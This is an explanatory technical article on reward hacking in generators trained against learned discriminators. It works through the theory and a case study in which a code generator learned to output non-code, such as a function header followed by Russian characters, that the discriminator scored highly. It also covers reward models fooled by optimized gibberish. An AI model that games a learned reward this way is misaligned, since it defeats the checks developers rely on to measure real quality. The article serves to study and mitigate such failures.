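# Reward hacking when a generator is trained against an underfit discriminator

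## How a generator is trained against a discriminator, and why unseen outputs can score highly

A generator is a network that produces text, code, images or music. It can be trained against a second network, the discriminator, which has learned to score how closely an output resembles a set of real or correct examples. Training adjusts the generator to raise its scores. Engineers use this method when nobody can write a formula for a good picture or a plausible program, but good examples are easy to collect.

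A discriminator's scores are reliable only on the kinds of output its training covered. A generator trained to raise those scores may end up producing a different kind of output that scores highly but is worthless. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a measured reward without doing what its designers meant it to measure. It requires two conditions, which have different causes: the discriminator must score some possible outputs much too high, and the generator must learn to produce them.

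### The two-network game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design, and compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In their notation D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an example x came from the real data and not from the generator. Both networks act on one quantity, where E stands for an average:

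V = E[log D(x)] over real examples + E[log(1 − D(x))] over generated examples

Training the discriminator raises V by moving D towards 1 on real examples and towards 0 on generated ones, which serve as its negatives. Training the generator lowers V by making it produce examples on which D is higher. The generator's update is easy to compute for images because an image is a grid of continuous numbers. The gradient of D gives the direction in which each pixel should change to raise D, and backpropagation computes the corresponding change to the generator's weights.

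Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game has a single optimum, at which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and D equals 1/2 everywhere. Their proof that training reaches this optimum assumes that the discriminator reaches its own optimum after every change to the generator, and that the generator changes in small steps. Neither assumption quite holds in practice. Training the discriminator to its optimum each time would take too much computation and would cause overfitting on a finite dataset, so they alternated k discriminator updates with one generator update. In their experiments they set k to 1, which requires the least computation. The discriminator then stays near its optimum only as long as the generator changes slowly.

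"Generative Adversarial Nets" warns near its end that "G must not be trained too much without updating D". Otherwise the generator can turn many different random inputs into the same output and lose the variety of the real data, which the paper calls the Helvetica scenario. When D is fixed, the generator's objective is the average of a fixed function over its own outputs, so the best it can do is put all its probability on whichever outputs have the highest D. Nothing in a fixed D rewards variety. The score of those outputs comes down only at the next discriminator update, when the negatives include many near-identical copies of them.

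The 2014 concern was about diversity, but the same reasoning shows that a worse failure can occur, because the output that a fixed D scores highest may not be realistic at all.

### Text and code need reinforcement learning

The discriminator's gradient can't be used in the same way when the generator produces text. A text generator outputs tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A pixel can be changed from 0.50 to 0.51, but no token lies one per cent of the way from one word to the next. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *SeqGAN* that a "slight change" based on the discriminator's gradient makes little sense for text, because the vocabulary probably has no token that corresponds to it.

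They got round this with reinforcement learning. The generator becomes a policy, each token is an action, and the discriminator's verdict on the finished sequence is the reward. Training samples sequences, scores them, and changes the policy's weights in the direction

E[R(y) × ∇ log π(y)]

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives the sequence y and R(y) is its reward. Sequences with high rewards become more probable. Since the discriminator can only judge a complete sequence, Yu and colleagues estimated the worth of each intermediate token by letting the generator finish the sequence several times over and averaging the scores. They kept the alternation of the original game, with periodic retraining of the discriminator on equal numbers of real and generated sequences.

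This rule does not use the discriminator's gradient. It requires only a number for each output, so any scoring system will work, and the generator learns only from outputs it has sampled.

Recent systems use the same basic setup. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) train a student chat model against a discriminator that learns to score a stronger teacher's responses above the student's. The discriminator's score for a student response is the student's reward. They train the student with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so an answer counts as good or bad relative to the others in its group.

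A reward model plays the same role in the training loop as a discriminator but learns from different labels. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as starting from a pretrained model, fitting a reward function to human annotators' judgements, and then training the policy to maximize that function. Developers usually freeze the reward model before training the policy. A discriminator needs no annotators, because each example's label is its source. However, it measures resemblance to a source, which is only a proxy for quality, and its negative examples change whenever the generator does. A frozen reward model has a fixed target, and nothing corrects it when the policy starts producing outputs that no annotator judged.

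The distinction between a discriminator and a reward model is blurry in practice. Ma and colleagues fit their discriminator with the Bradley–Terry loss, a standard tool for learning from preferences, which trains the model to score one item in a pair above the other. Once a discriminator is frozen, it serves as a reward model for the policy.

### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They consider a true reward and a proxy, which is an imperfect measure of it. The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward.

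Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0), although the true reward is lower (1 against 2). A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although it scores some unequal choices the same, it never scores a worse choice above a better one.

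Such safe proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Almost every learned discriminator is therefore hackable in their sense. This means that some change of policy would raise the discriminator's score while lowering the true reward, but not that a given training run will make that change.

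*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition that is closer to what an engineer would want to know. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning, and counts optimizing a proxy as reward hacking if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy. In its driving example, average speed tracks commute time well in ordinary traffic, and a policy that maximizes average speed is hacking if it earns less true reward than typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition for a hackable proxy as J(π*) < J(π_ref), where π* is the best policy by the proxy, π_ref is the base policy and J is the true reward. The correlation requirement suits discriminators, which people trust because they track quality on ordinary outputs.

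### The ideal score is a ratio of two densities

For a fixed generator, Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the discriminator that maximizes V:

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

Here p_data(x) is how often x occurs among real examples and p_gen(x) is how often the generator produces it. Most discriminators compute a raw score first and squash it into a probability with the sigmoid function, sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Undo the squashing, and the ideal raw score is log D*/(1 − D*), which simplifies to

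log [p_data(x) / p_gen(x)]

Ma and colleagues prove the matching result for their Bradley–Terry discriminator, whose ideal score is the log of the teacher's probability divided by the negatives' probability, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In their example, the teacher produces response type A 80% of the time and type B 20% of the time, while the student produces A 20% of the time and B 80%. Ignoring the constant, the ideal score is log 4 for A and log 1/4 for B, so A leads by log 16, or about 2.77.

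This ratio does not measure quality directly, so an output can score highly just because it is rarer among the negatives than among the real examples. The same output's score can also change when the negatives change.

If an output appears in neither set, the ratio is zero over zero. The theorem of Ma and colleagues avoids this case by assuming that both probabilities are positive for every response. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in their proof that the discriminator "does not need to be defined" outside the region that the data and the generator cover between them. That was fine for their purpose, because an output that neither produces contributes nothing to V. But an optimal discriminator could then give such an output any score, which matters a great deal when the generator is about to start producing it.

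Training can leave a discriminator's score unconstrained even on outputs that both sources could produce. A language model's last step, the softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities that are all positive, so every permitted sequence of tokens has some chance of appearing. But many sequences are too improbable to appear in practice. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) observes in a related setting that many correct answers are so improbable that finite sampling effectively never produces them, and the same is true of worthless answers. A discriminator learns from samples, and a hundred thousand samples carry no information about an output with a probability of one in a billion under both sources. The ratio of those two probabilities is still defined, but nothing in training makes the discriminator's score match it.

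The discriminator's training data can also stop covering outputs it once included. Ma and colleagues describe a student whose typical failure shifts from hallucinated answers to unhelpful refusals. If the discriminator's negatives come only from the latest version of the student, they will no longer include hallucinations, even though the student could start producing them again.

### What a network does where it has no data

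A trained discriminator returns a score for every input, even where its training data don't determine the score. In those cases the network extrapolates, and how it extrapolates depends on its architecture and on how training went.

The best-known result comes from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), which shows that a classifier built from the rectifier function max(0, t) approaches 100% confidence on almost any input if that input is multiplied by a large enough factor. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region its raw scores are linear functions plus a constant. As the input is scaled up, it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. From then on, each class's raw score changes at a steady rate, so the gap between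 the leading class and the rest grows without limit. The only condition is that no two classes have exactly the same slope, which a normally trained network will satisfy. In a radial basis function network, an older design, scores depend on closeness to the training examples, so the network returns roughly equal probabilities for inputs far from all of them.

Far from its training data, a discriminator can be confident that an output is real or that it is fake, depending on the direction. Even if only half of these outputs scored as real, the generator could get high scores by producing them.

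The theorem does not carry over directly to text, because it needs inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that it does not strictly apply even to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, though they could still construct images that drew high confidence. A text discriminator's inputs are more restricted still. They are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and each token enters the network as a fixed list of numbers that cannot be scaled up.

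Modern text models also contain layer normalization, a step that rescales a layer's activity to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that a single such step keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded at any distance from its training data, while without one, some training sets make predictions grow without limit. The guarantee applies to training by gradient descent and to the average over random starting points. Ziomek and colleagues also show that a network with layer normalization can have weights that fit the training data perfectly but give unbounded outputs. Even a bounded score can be high enough to matter, since a raw score of 7 already gives D = 0.999.

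Other evidence suggests that unseen outputs need not score highly. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained models on seven image datasets and one text dataset, then tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data. The predictions tended to drift towards a constant value, close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker activity in the later layers, so the network's constant terms came to dominate. Inputs optimized to fool the network were an exception.

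For a discriminator trained on equal numbers of real and generated examples, the best guess without seeing the input is D = 1/2. If the discriminator follows the pattern that Kang and colleagues found, it will give unfamiliar outputs a score of about 0.5. That is a large improvement for a generator whose ordinary outputs score 0.12. Training can therefore favor unfamiliar outputs that score well below 1, as long as they score higher than the generator's current outputs.

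### A discriminator with one feature

A toy example makes the possible causes easier to separate. Suppose a discriminator of computer code boils each output down to a single number z. Correct code lands at z = 0, buggy code at z = 1, and training has produced the score

D(z) = sigmoid(2 − 4z)

Correct code gets 0.88 and buggy code 0.12, so on everything in its training set the discriminator does its job. Then the generator produces something that isn't code, and this happens to land at z = −3. Its raw score is 2 + 12 = 14, and D exceeds 0.999. The model has learned that lower z is better, which was true for as long as all outputs lay between 0 and 1. (The case is less artificial than it looks: the generator that Li, Mao and Ryu, in *Adversarial RL for Hard-Negative Code Generation*, trained against a discriminator of this kind learned to output text that was not code.)

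Adding non-code to the negatives and retraining cannot fix this discriminator, because its score is a monotone function of z, meaning that it only rises or only falls as z increases. Correct code, at z = 0, lies between buggy code at 1 and non-code at −3, so no monotone score can rank it above both. Fitting the same one-feature model to the three kinds of output with equal weight gives scores of about 0.37 for correct code, 0.47 for buggy code and 0.16 for non-code. Non-code no longer scores highly, but buggy code now scores higher than correct code.

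A slightly more flexible model, with a z² term in its raw score, can put all three kinds of output in the right order. One such score is 2 − (8/3)z − (4/3)z². This curve peaks at z = −1, though, where D is 0.97.

| Output | z | Original score | Same model, refitted with non-code | Score with a z² term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 0 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Buggy code | 1 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
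| Non-code | −3 | above 0.999 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Something not yet seen | −1 | 0.998 | 0.29 | 0.97 |

If another kind of junk output is at −1, the repaired discriminator will score it above correct code, and someone will have to repair the discriminator again.

People use "underfit" for three different faults in a discriminator. The original model lacked data, because no non-code example in its training set constrained its output at z = −3. The refitted model had the data but lacked capacity. No setting of its two parameters could express the right answer, so more negative examples would not help.

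The remaining fault, which the 2014 warning is about, is too few discriminator updates. Suppose the model starts from the original score, with a z² term added at weight zero, and is trained by gradient descent on the non-code example at a learning rate of 0.01. It now has enough data and capacity. Each step at first lowers the raw score of non-code by about 0.9, and D takes 17 steps to fall below one half. If the generator is updated after every discriminator step, as in the original recipe with k = 1, non-code keeps scoring well for about 16 generator updates after the first example of it enters the training set. By then, the generator may be producing little else.

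All three faults give the generator high scores for worthless outputs, so those scores alone can't show which fault is present. Each needs a different remedy: new negatives, a more expressive discriminator, or more discriminator steps per generator step.

### How a rare output takes over

A hole in the score does no harm while the generator stays away from it. Developers usually try to keep it away with a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving its distribution of outputs away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues give the reason: the penalty keeps the policy close to the outputs on which the reward model learned, where its errors should be small. Training then maximizes

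average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where KL is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(π/π_ref), and β sets the price.

This problem has an exact solution, which Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, use to explain why overestimates are so damaging:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The optimal policy gives each output its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β), divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z cancels when we compare two outputs, so the ratio of their probabilities is the ratio of their reference probabilities times exp(reward difference/β).

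Suppose the reference model produces an output once in a million samples, and the learned reward scores it 5 points above everything else. At β = 1, the exponential factor is e^5, about 148, so the output's weight relative to all the others is a negligible 0.00015. At β = 0.25, the factor is e^20, about 485 million, which raises the relative weight to 485, and the policy produces this output 99.8% of the time.

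| β | Weight relative to all other outputs | Share of the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00015 | 0.015% |
| 0.5 | 0.022 | 2.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 17 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 485 | 99.8% |

The share of junk outputs rises abruptly as β falls. At β = 0.5, about one sample in 45 is junk, and a reader might dismiss it as noise. At β = 0.3, almost every sample is junk.

An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem. If the reference model produces an output once in a million samples, an error of 5 points on that output adds only 25 × 0.000001, or 0.000025, to the reward model's mean squared error on those samples. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a small prediction error on reference data does not by itself guarantee a good optimized policy, because the exponential weighting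 magnifies errors where the reward is high.

Training magnifies the reward model's errors only when they make the reward too high. If the reward had been 5 points too low on the same rare output, the policy would have lost something it almost never produced. Agrawal and colleagues prove a similar asymmetry for best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps one that the reward model approves. False rejections only slow the process, since drawing enough samples makes up for them, but false approvals limit how often the selected answer is right. If one in ten sampled answers is right, and the reward model approves every right answer and one in ten wrong ones, the selected answer is right at most 53% of the time, however many samples are drawn.

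How large an advantage a bad output can get depends partly on whether the reward is bounded. Yu and colleagues used D itself as the reward. D lies between 0 and 1, so one output's reward can exceed another's by at most 1, and a one-in-a-million output could become dominant only if β fell below about 0.07. Ma and colleagues use a raw score without such limits. In the toy example, non-code scores 0.12 higher than correct code if the reward is D, and 12 higher if it is the raw score. Methods that standardize the scores remove some of the protection that D provides. In a GRPO group of eight with seven equal scores and one higher, the highest-scoring output gets an advantage of about 2.5 whether the gap is 0.12 or 12.

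The penalty can also fail in theory. Kwa and colleagues proved that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are not very rare, some policies have arbitrarily high reward, almost no KL divergence and no more true quality than the base model. Such a policy can produce enormously overrated outputs a tiny fraction of the time. The penalty does work when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models whose errors looked light-tailed, but they doubted that errors are independent of true quality in practice. Measurements on frozen reward models do find that true quality falls once a policy has moved far enough from where it started.

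### The output has to turn up first

The formula for π* describes where training would end if it took every possible output into account. In practice, an output's reward affects training only once that output has been sampled. An output with probability p appears at least once in n samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 512 samples per update, the one-in-a-million output has about a 40% chance of appearing in the first thousand updates.

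Studies of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program checks the answers suggest that this limit matters in practice, and that training mostly changes how often a model gives outputs it could already produce. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the positions in a text where training had changed the model's predictions most. With the DAPO training method, only about 5% of the trained model's top-ranked tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model. With SimpleRL, almost none did. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after such training on a large set of questions, with up to thousands of attempts at each. One trained model solved 48 questions that its base model never had, but no longer solved 175 that the base model could.

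An output's rarity gives only limited protection against reward hacking. A rare output can consist entirely of common tokens. For example, twenty tokens in a row, each with a probability of one half, make a sequence with a probability of about one in a million. More importantly, the generator can usually reach rare outputs gradually. In the toy example, the score keeps rising as z falls from 1 to −3. An output at z = −0.5 scores 0.98, better than correct code, and is presumably less strange than an output at −3. Reinforcing it shifts the generator's distribution, so outputs slightly further along, which were rare before, start to appear regularly. An output that has a one-in-a-million probability at the start of training can therefore become much more likely later.

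A generator is unlikely to exploit an isolated spike in the score if no gradual rise leads up to it. Kwa and colleagues used an optimizer to search for token sequences that a reward model would score highly, and found some that the base model gave a probability of around e^(−1340). Producing the best of them 1% of the time would have added more than 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. That gain is too small to justify the divergence, and sampling would practically never produce the sequence by chance.

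So an output can be new to a discriminator and still be harmless, either because it scores badly or because the generator can't produce it. Optimization tends to find the new outputs that score highly and that the generator can produce. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that a leading reward model scored random token sequences far below reference answers, but scored token sequences found by optimization far above those answers. A developer who had tested that reward model on random tokens would have concluded that it was sound.

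## A code generator that learned to output text that was not code

Language models learn mostly from working code, so their training data contain few realistic bugs. In 2025, Li, Mao and Ryu tried to fill that gap in a Stanford course project. They trained the generator mentioned in the toy example above to turn a correct program into a broken version that is hard to tell from the original. They call such a program a hard negative. A developer can pair it with the correct version and train another model to prefer the correct one.

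Earlier methods produced buggy code by applying fixed rules or retrieving similar snippets. Li and colleagues expected a generator trained against a discriminator to produce subtler bugs, and for most of the run its outputs looked roughly as they had hoped. Then some outputs stopped being code, and after about 1,950 training steps the generator collapsed.

### One small model in two roles

Both networks started as Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a code model with about half a billion parameters. The generator still wrote text. The discriminator instead had a classification layer that output D, the estimated probability that a snippet was a correct reference solution.

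The programs came from MBPP, a public set of 974 short Python exercises for beginners. Each exercise has a description, a reference solution and three unit tests, which run the program on sample inputs and check the results. To save computation, Li and colleagues kept only exercises whose reference solution was shorter than 256 characters. That left 385 for training and 405 for testing.

They began with a warm start to give the generator some practice at breaking code. They wrote 13 mutation rules, such as swapping two variables, shifting the end of a loop by one or inserting an infinite loop. They applied a random rule to each reference solution, and tried again if the result still passed its tests. Then they fine-tuned the generator for ten minutes to turn each solution into its mutant.

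The next stage was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the policy's probabilities. At each step the generator received eight reference solutions and returned an altered version of each, and a KL penalty penalized it for drifting away from the warm-started model. The run lasted about 2,000 steps, produced about 16,000 outputs, and took four and a half hours on one GPU.

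The discriminator trained alongside the generator, using the reference solutions in the current batch as positives and random draws from a buffer as negatives. The buffer started with the rule-based mutants and later added the generator's own failing programs. Li and colleagues found that the buffer made the discriminator's scores more stable from one update to the next.

A discriminator learns from labelled examples, which is much faster than learning from rewards, so it tends to outpace the generator. Once nearly every output scores close to zero, the scores no longer show which changes to the generator help. Li and colleagues therefore paused the discriminator's updates whenever its average score, D, for generated code over ten steps fell below 0.4, and resumed them when the average rose above 0.6.

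### What a convincing bug was worth

The reward combined three measurements. The unit tests showed whether the program was broken. The discriminator's score, D, was supposed to show whether it looked correct. The ratio e measured similarity to the reference solution as the number of overlapping characters divided by the length of the longer program.

An output that passed all its tests earned D + e − 3, which is never more than −1. An output that failed a test, or did not even compile, earned

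−log[(1 − D)(1 − e) + ε]

where ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Li and colleagues also capped the total at 10.

Without ε, the formula is the sum of −log(1 − D) and −log(1 − e). Each term grows without limit as its variable, D or e, approaches 1. A large enough gain in D can therefore offset any loss of similarity.

Before the collapse, Li and colleagues saved a checkpoint of both networks. At that checkpoint, the generator's failing outputs on the training exercises averaged D = 0.17 and e = 0.95. An output with exactly those values receives a reward of about 3.2, almost all of it from similarity.

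The table compares this with a hypothetical non-code output that has e = 0.3. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the generator repeated the header of a function for the area of a triangle and then added Russian characters. The value of 0.3 is about right for that output because the header has 22 characters and the whole reference solution, with normal indentation, has about 70.

| Output | D | e | Reward from D | Reward from e | Total |
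|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average values at the checkpoint | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 3.00 | 3.2 |
| One changed character in 150 | 0.17 | 0.993 | 0.19 | 5.01 | 5.2 |
| Non-code (hypothetical) | 0.67 | 0.3 | 1.11 | 0.36 | 1.5 |
| Non-code (hypothetical) | 0.94 | 0.3 | 2.81 | 0.36 | 3.2 |
| Non-code (hypothetical) | 0.999 | 0.3 | 6.91 | 0.36 | 7.3 |

Non-code gets a higher reward than the checkpoint's typical output once D exceeds about 0.94. It needs a D above 0.992 to get a higher reward than a 150-character program with one changed character. The saved discriminator gave an average of only 0.67 to the generator's outputs that passed their tests, most of which were probably exact copies of correct solutions. So non-code would get the higher reward only if the discriminator scored it well above real, correct code. A network can do this when it extrapolates, as the one-feature discriminator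 did, but Li and colleagues say only that their Russian example had a high reward and don't report its D.

The formula has a deeper problem. A broken program is by definition a negative and should score zero, so any reward the generator gets from D comes from a mistake by the discriminator. Li and colleagues wanted one kind of mistake, where a program is so nearly correct that the discriminator misses the bug. But the D term gives just as much reward when the discriminator mistakes a string of Russian characters for a correct program, and only e favors the subtle bug.

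Li and colleagues describe the training as a perpetual game of cat and mouse. In the original two-network game, training can end when the generator matches the real data, but they note that their generator loses reward if it does so, because correct code passes the tests.

The KL penalty was probably too weak to stop non-code from taking over. Li and colleagues started its coefficient at 0.2. Non-code at D = 0.999 gets about 4.1 more reward than the checkpoint's typical output, enough to offset a KL divergence of about 20 (4.1 / 0.2). A policy that produces only non-code has a KL divergence of at least −log p, where p is the probability of non-code under the reference model. The extra reward would offset that minimum penalty even if p were as low as one in 700 million.

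A divergence of 20 is far outside the normal range. Li and colleagues used TRL, Hugging Face's training library, and the company's *Training FAQ* recommends keeping the divergence between 0 and 10. According to *PPO Trainer*, an older version of the library adjusts the coefficient by default to hold the divergence near 6. This adjustment would counteract the policy's drift, but Li and colleagues don't say whether their run used it.

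### What the generator produced before the collapse

Li and colleagues compared the saved generator with the warm-started one and with the mutation rules. The averages for D and e cover only the outputs that failed their tests.

| Source of the programs | Exercises | Failed tests | Average D | Average e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation rules | Training | 100% | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Mutation rules | Test | 100% | 0.06 | 0.91 |
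| Warm-started generator | Training | 85% | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Warm-started generator | Test | 74% | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Generator after PPO | Training | 89% | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Generator after PPO | Test | 83% | 0.18 | 0.97 |

Reinforcement learning raised both D and e on exercises inside and outside the training set. Li and colleagues point out that the failure rates are harder to compare, because they gave the PPO-trained generator up to five attempts per exercise and kept the first broken program, but gave the warm-started generator only one attempt.

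The rise in D is also ambiguous. The generator was trained to raise this discriminator's scores, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it could do so by exploiting regions where the discriminator was underfit. D averaged 0.17 across outputs, with a standard deviation of 0.29, so a minority of outputs must have scored far above the average.

They then sorted the 385 outputs for the training exercises by hand, giving some programs more than one label, for a total of 428 labels. The most common changes were commenting out a line (154 labels), renaming a variable (103) and altering a constant (62). One typical output replaced the closing square bracket at the end of a program with a round one. They used the label "gibberish" nine times.

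Many of these programs are close to the original, but their bugs are easy to detect. A person might overlook a wrong bracket, whereas Python reports it before running any code. The generator had learned the easiest way to earn the similarity reward, which was to break a program by changing as few characters as possible. It was already falling short of the goal of making bugs that are hard to recognize, although nothing had gone visibly wrong in training.

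Another 44 outputs, or 11.4% of the 385, were unchanged copies of the reference solution. The same share passed the tests. The generator seems to have returned working code in all five of its attempts at each of these exercises, even though working code never earned more than −1, so its outputs had apparently become quite repetitive.

As a final check, Li and colleagues used the broken programs to train another small model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred program in a pair relative to the other. They measured the model's pass@1, the share of exercises it solves on the first attempt.

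| Training of the second model | Pass@1 on test exercises |
|---|---|
| None | 0.365 |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions only | 0.353 |
| DPO with rule-based negatives | 0.415 |
| DPO with the generator's negatives | 0.420 |

The gap between 0.420 and 0.415 is too small to show a real difference. It amounts to two exercises out of 405 (170 solved versus 168), and the sampling error on each score is about 2.5 percentage points. On a validation set of 38 exercises, the model trained on the generator's negatives scored 0.500, the same as the model with no further training. The results are some evidence that pairing correct code with buggy code helps, but almost no evidence that a trained generator is better than 13 simple rules.

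### How the run failed

Early in training, the generator's reward from D fell after each discriminator update, then recovered as the generator found new changes that scored well. This was intended. Over the run, the recoveries became slower and weaker. Li and colleagues explain that the policy's probability became concentrated on fewer outputs, so it sampled fewer new ones, while the discriminator kept improving.

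As a result, the generator could earn little reward from the discriminator with ordinary bugs. Some of its outputs in this period were not code, and the Russian example earned a high reward when the generator produced it. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator's training, which had not included non-code. The generator collapsed near step 1,950 and did not recover. Li and colleagues say non-code outputs were a good sign that a collapse was imminent.

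Non-code outputs can't have been extremely rare. The generator had produced about 15,600 outputs by step 1,950, and an output with a constant probability of one in a million would have had only a 1.5% chance of appearing among them. At the last checkpoint, about 2% of outputs were gibberish. At that rate, roughly one in six batches of eight outputs contains some, so PPO had many opportunities to reinforce gibberish if it scored well.

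Unit tests would normally prevent this problem, because a generator trained to write working programs earns nothing for Russian characters that fail the tests. Here the reward required the output to fail. A function header followed by Russian characters doesn't compile, so it met that requirement as fully as an ingenious bug would. The tests excluded only correct programs, so keeping the remaining outputs recognizable as code depended entirely on D and e.

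The pausing rule may have made things worse by stopping the discriminator from learning until the exploit was already widespread. At the checkpoint, D averaged about 0.23 over all outputs, including those that passed. If the average was similar during training, it was well below 0.4 and the rule had paused the discriminator. Suppose the generator then began to produce non-code that scored 0.999. Updates would resume only when the ten-step average passed 0.6, which would require about half of all outputs to be non-code.

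Even after updates resumed, the discriminator might have seen few non-code examples. Li and colleagues don't say whether the buffer kept all the failing programs it received. If it did, it held about 14,000 by that point, which would help the discriminator retain what it had learned earlier but slow its learning from new examples. Ten steps with half the outputs non-code would add 40 more, and with eight random draws per update, only about one update in 44 would include any of those 40. If each new program instead replaced the old one for the same exercise, more than half of the updates would include at least one non-code example.

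### Other explanations for the collapse

Li and colleagues write in their results that the collapse was "likely triggered by reward hacking". In their discussion, they state without qualification that the generator produced non-code, the discriminator was quickly defeated, and the generator then collapsed. The evidence fits the more cautious wording better, because it consists of one training run of a small model, described in a course report, with a single printed example of non-code and no scores for it.

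The paper reports that the smoothed similarity reward stayed above 2.0 (e of about 0.86) throughout training, which is hard to reconcile with the generator simply switching to gibberish. If all outputs had become non-code with e = 0.3, the smoothed curve would have fallen below 2.0 within about five steps. Either "throughout" leaves out the final 50 steps, or the collapsed generator's outputs still shared most of their characters with the reference solutions.

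A fault in the KL penalty could also have produced worthless text. The library estimates the divergence from the sampled tokens. Hugging Face warns that some sampling settings, including a minimum output length, can make this estimate negative. The penalty then turns into a bonus, which may be easier for the policy to raise than the real reward. Li and colleagues don't list their sampling settings. They recorded the divergence but don't use it when they explain the collapse.

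Ordinary training instability could also have caused the collapse. Li and colleagues describe the method as sensitive to learning rates, clipping thresholds and the scale of the rewards, and PPO can fail for such reasons without any exploit. Telling these explanations apart would require D, e and the estimated divergence for individual outputs in the last hundred steps. A jump in D on non-code just before the collapse would suggest reward hacking, while a divergence below zero would suggest that the penalty was the cause.

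The claim that non-code earned a high reward is better supported, because Li and colleagues observed it directly. The mechanism they propose is plausible and consistent with the reward formula, but whether it ended the run is uncertain.

### Adding non-code to the discriminator's training

Li and colleagues suggest pretraining the discriminator on both code and non-code, which addresses the cause they identify. A network with half a billion parameters can surely learn to tell Russian text from Python, so it should not have the capacity problem of the one-feature model. But non-code is a broad category, and training on Russian prose may not lower the score the discriminator gives to random punctuation, or to a program that repeats one line 50 times.

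Closing such holes can take many rounds of training, as an older experiment with chat responses shows. In *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a discriminator to tell human replies from generated ones, and repeatedly trained a generator to get higher scores from it. Early generators succeeded with ungrammatical text of a kind the discriminator had not yet trained on. By the fifth round, one was answering the question "Why does anything exist?" in garbled mock-biblical English. After each round, the researchers added the new outputs to the discriminator's negative examples. The discriminator's accuracy stayed above 75% only after about 30 rounds.

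The method eventually worked. The final discriminator was right 85% of the time against the most damaging of the trained generators. A version trained more like a standard GAN, with only the latest negatives and no generator resets, was right 41% of the time.

Gao and colleagues also used a pausing rule, but theirs protects against a weak discriminator. The generator trains until the discriminator's accuracy drops below a lower threshold. The discriminator then trains until its accuracy exceeds an upper threshold on the outputs of every past round, or until it reaches a step limit. The Stanford rule holds the discriminator back when it is ahead, but doesn't require the discriminator to handle the latest exploit before the generator continues.

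The other difference is that Gao and colleagues reset the generator to its pretrained weights at the start of every round. They had found that once a generator learned to write disfluent text, it was hard to train back towards well-formed text. With these resets, a collapse ruins only one round, whereas in the Stanford run it ended the training.

### Checking that the output is code

The second proposal is a code-validity head, an extra output of the discriminator that estimates whether a snippet is code. This would help with the kinds of non-code in its training data, but because its score is also learned, it could be as wrong as D about other kinds.

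Python syntax can be checked exactly, because a parser either accepts a program or rejects it, and training can't change which programs it accepts. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) built such a check into reinforcement learning with a learned reward model for code. An answer gets a reward of zero unless it contains exactly one block of code and that code parses. An answer that passes gets log(1 + e^z), where z is the reward model's raw score. This is always positive, so an answer that fails the check can never outscore one that passes.

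They tested the check with Skywork's general-purpose reward model. With the check and the reshaped score, the trained generator scored 2 to 4 percentage points higher on each of four coding benchmarks. In a larger run, training against the Skywork model collapsed and answers grew very long, while training with their own reward model and the check stayed stable. Because the reward model also differed, this comparison can't show that the check prevented a collapse. The reward also fell sharply during the Skywork collapse, which would be unexpected if the generator had found an easy way to score highly.

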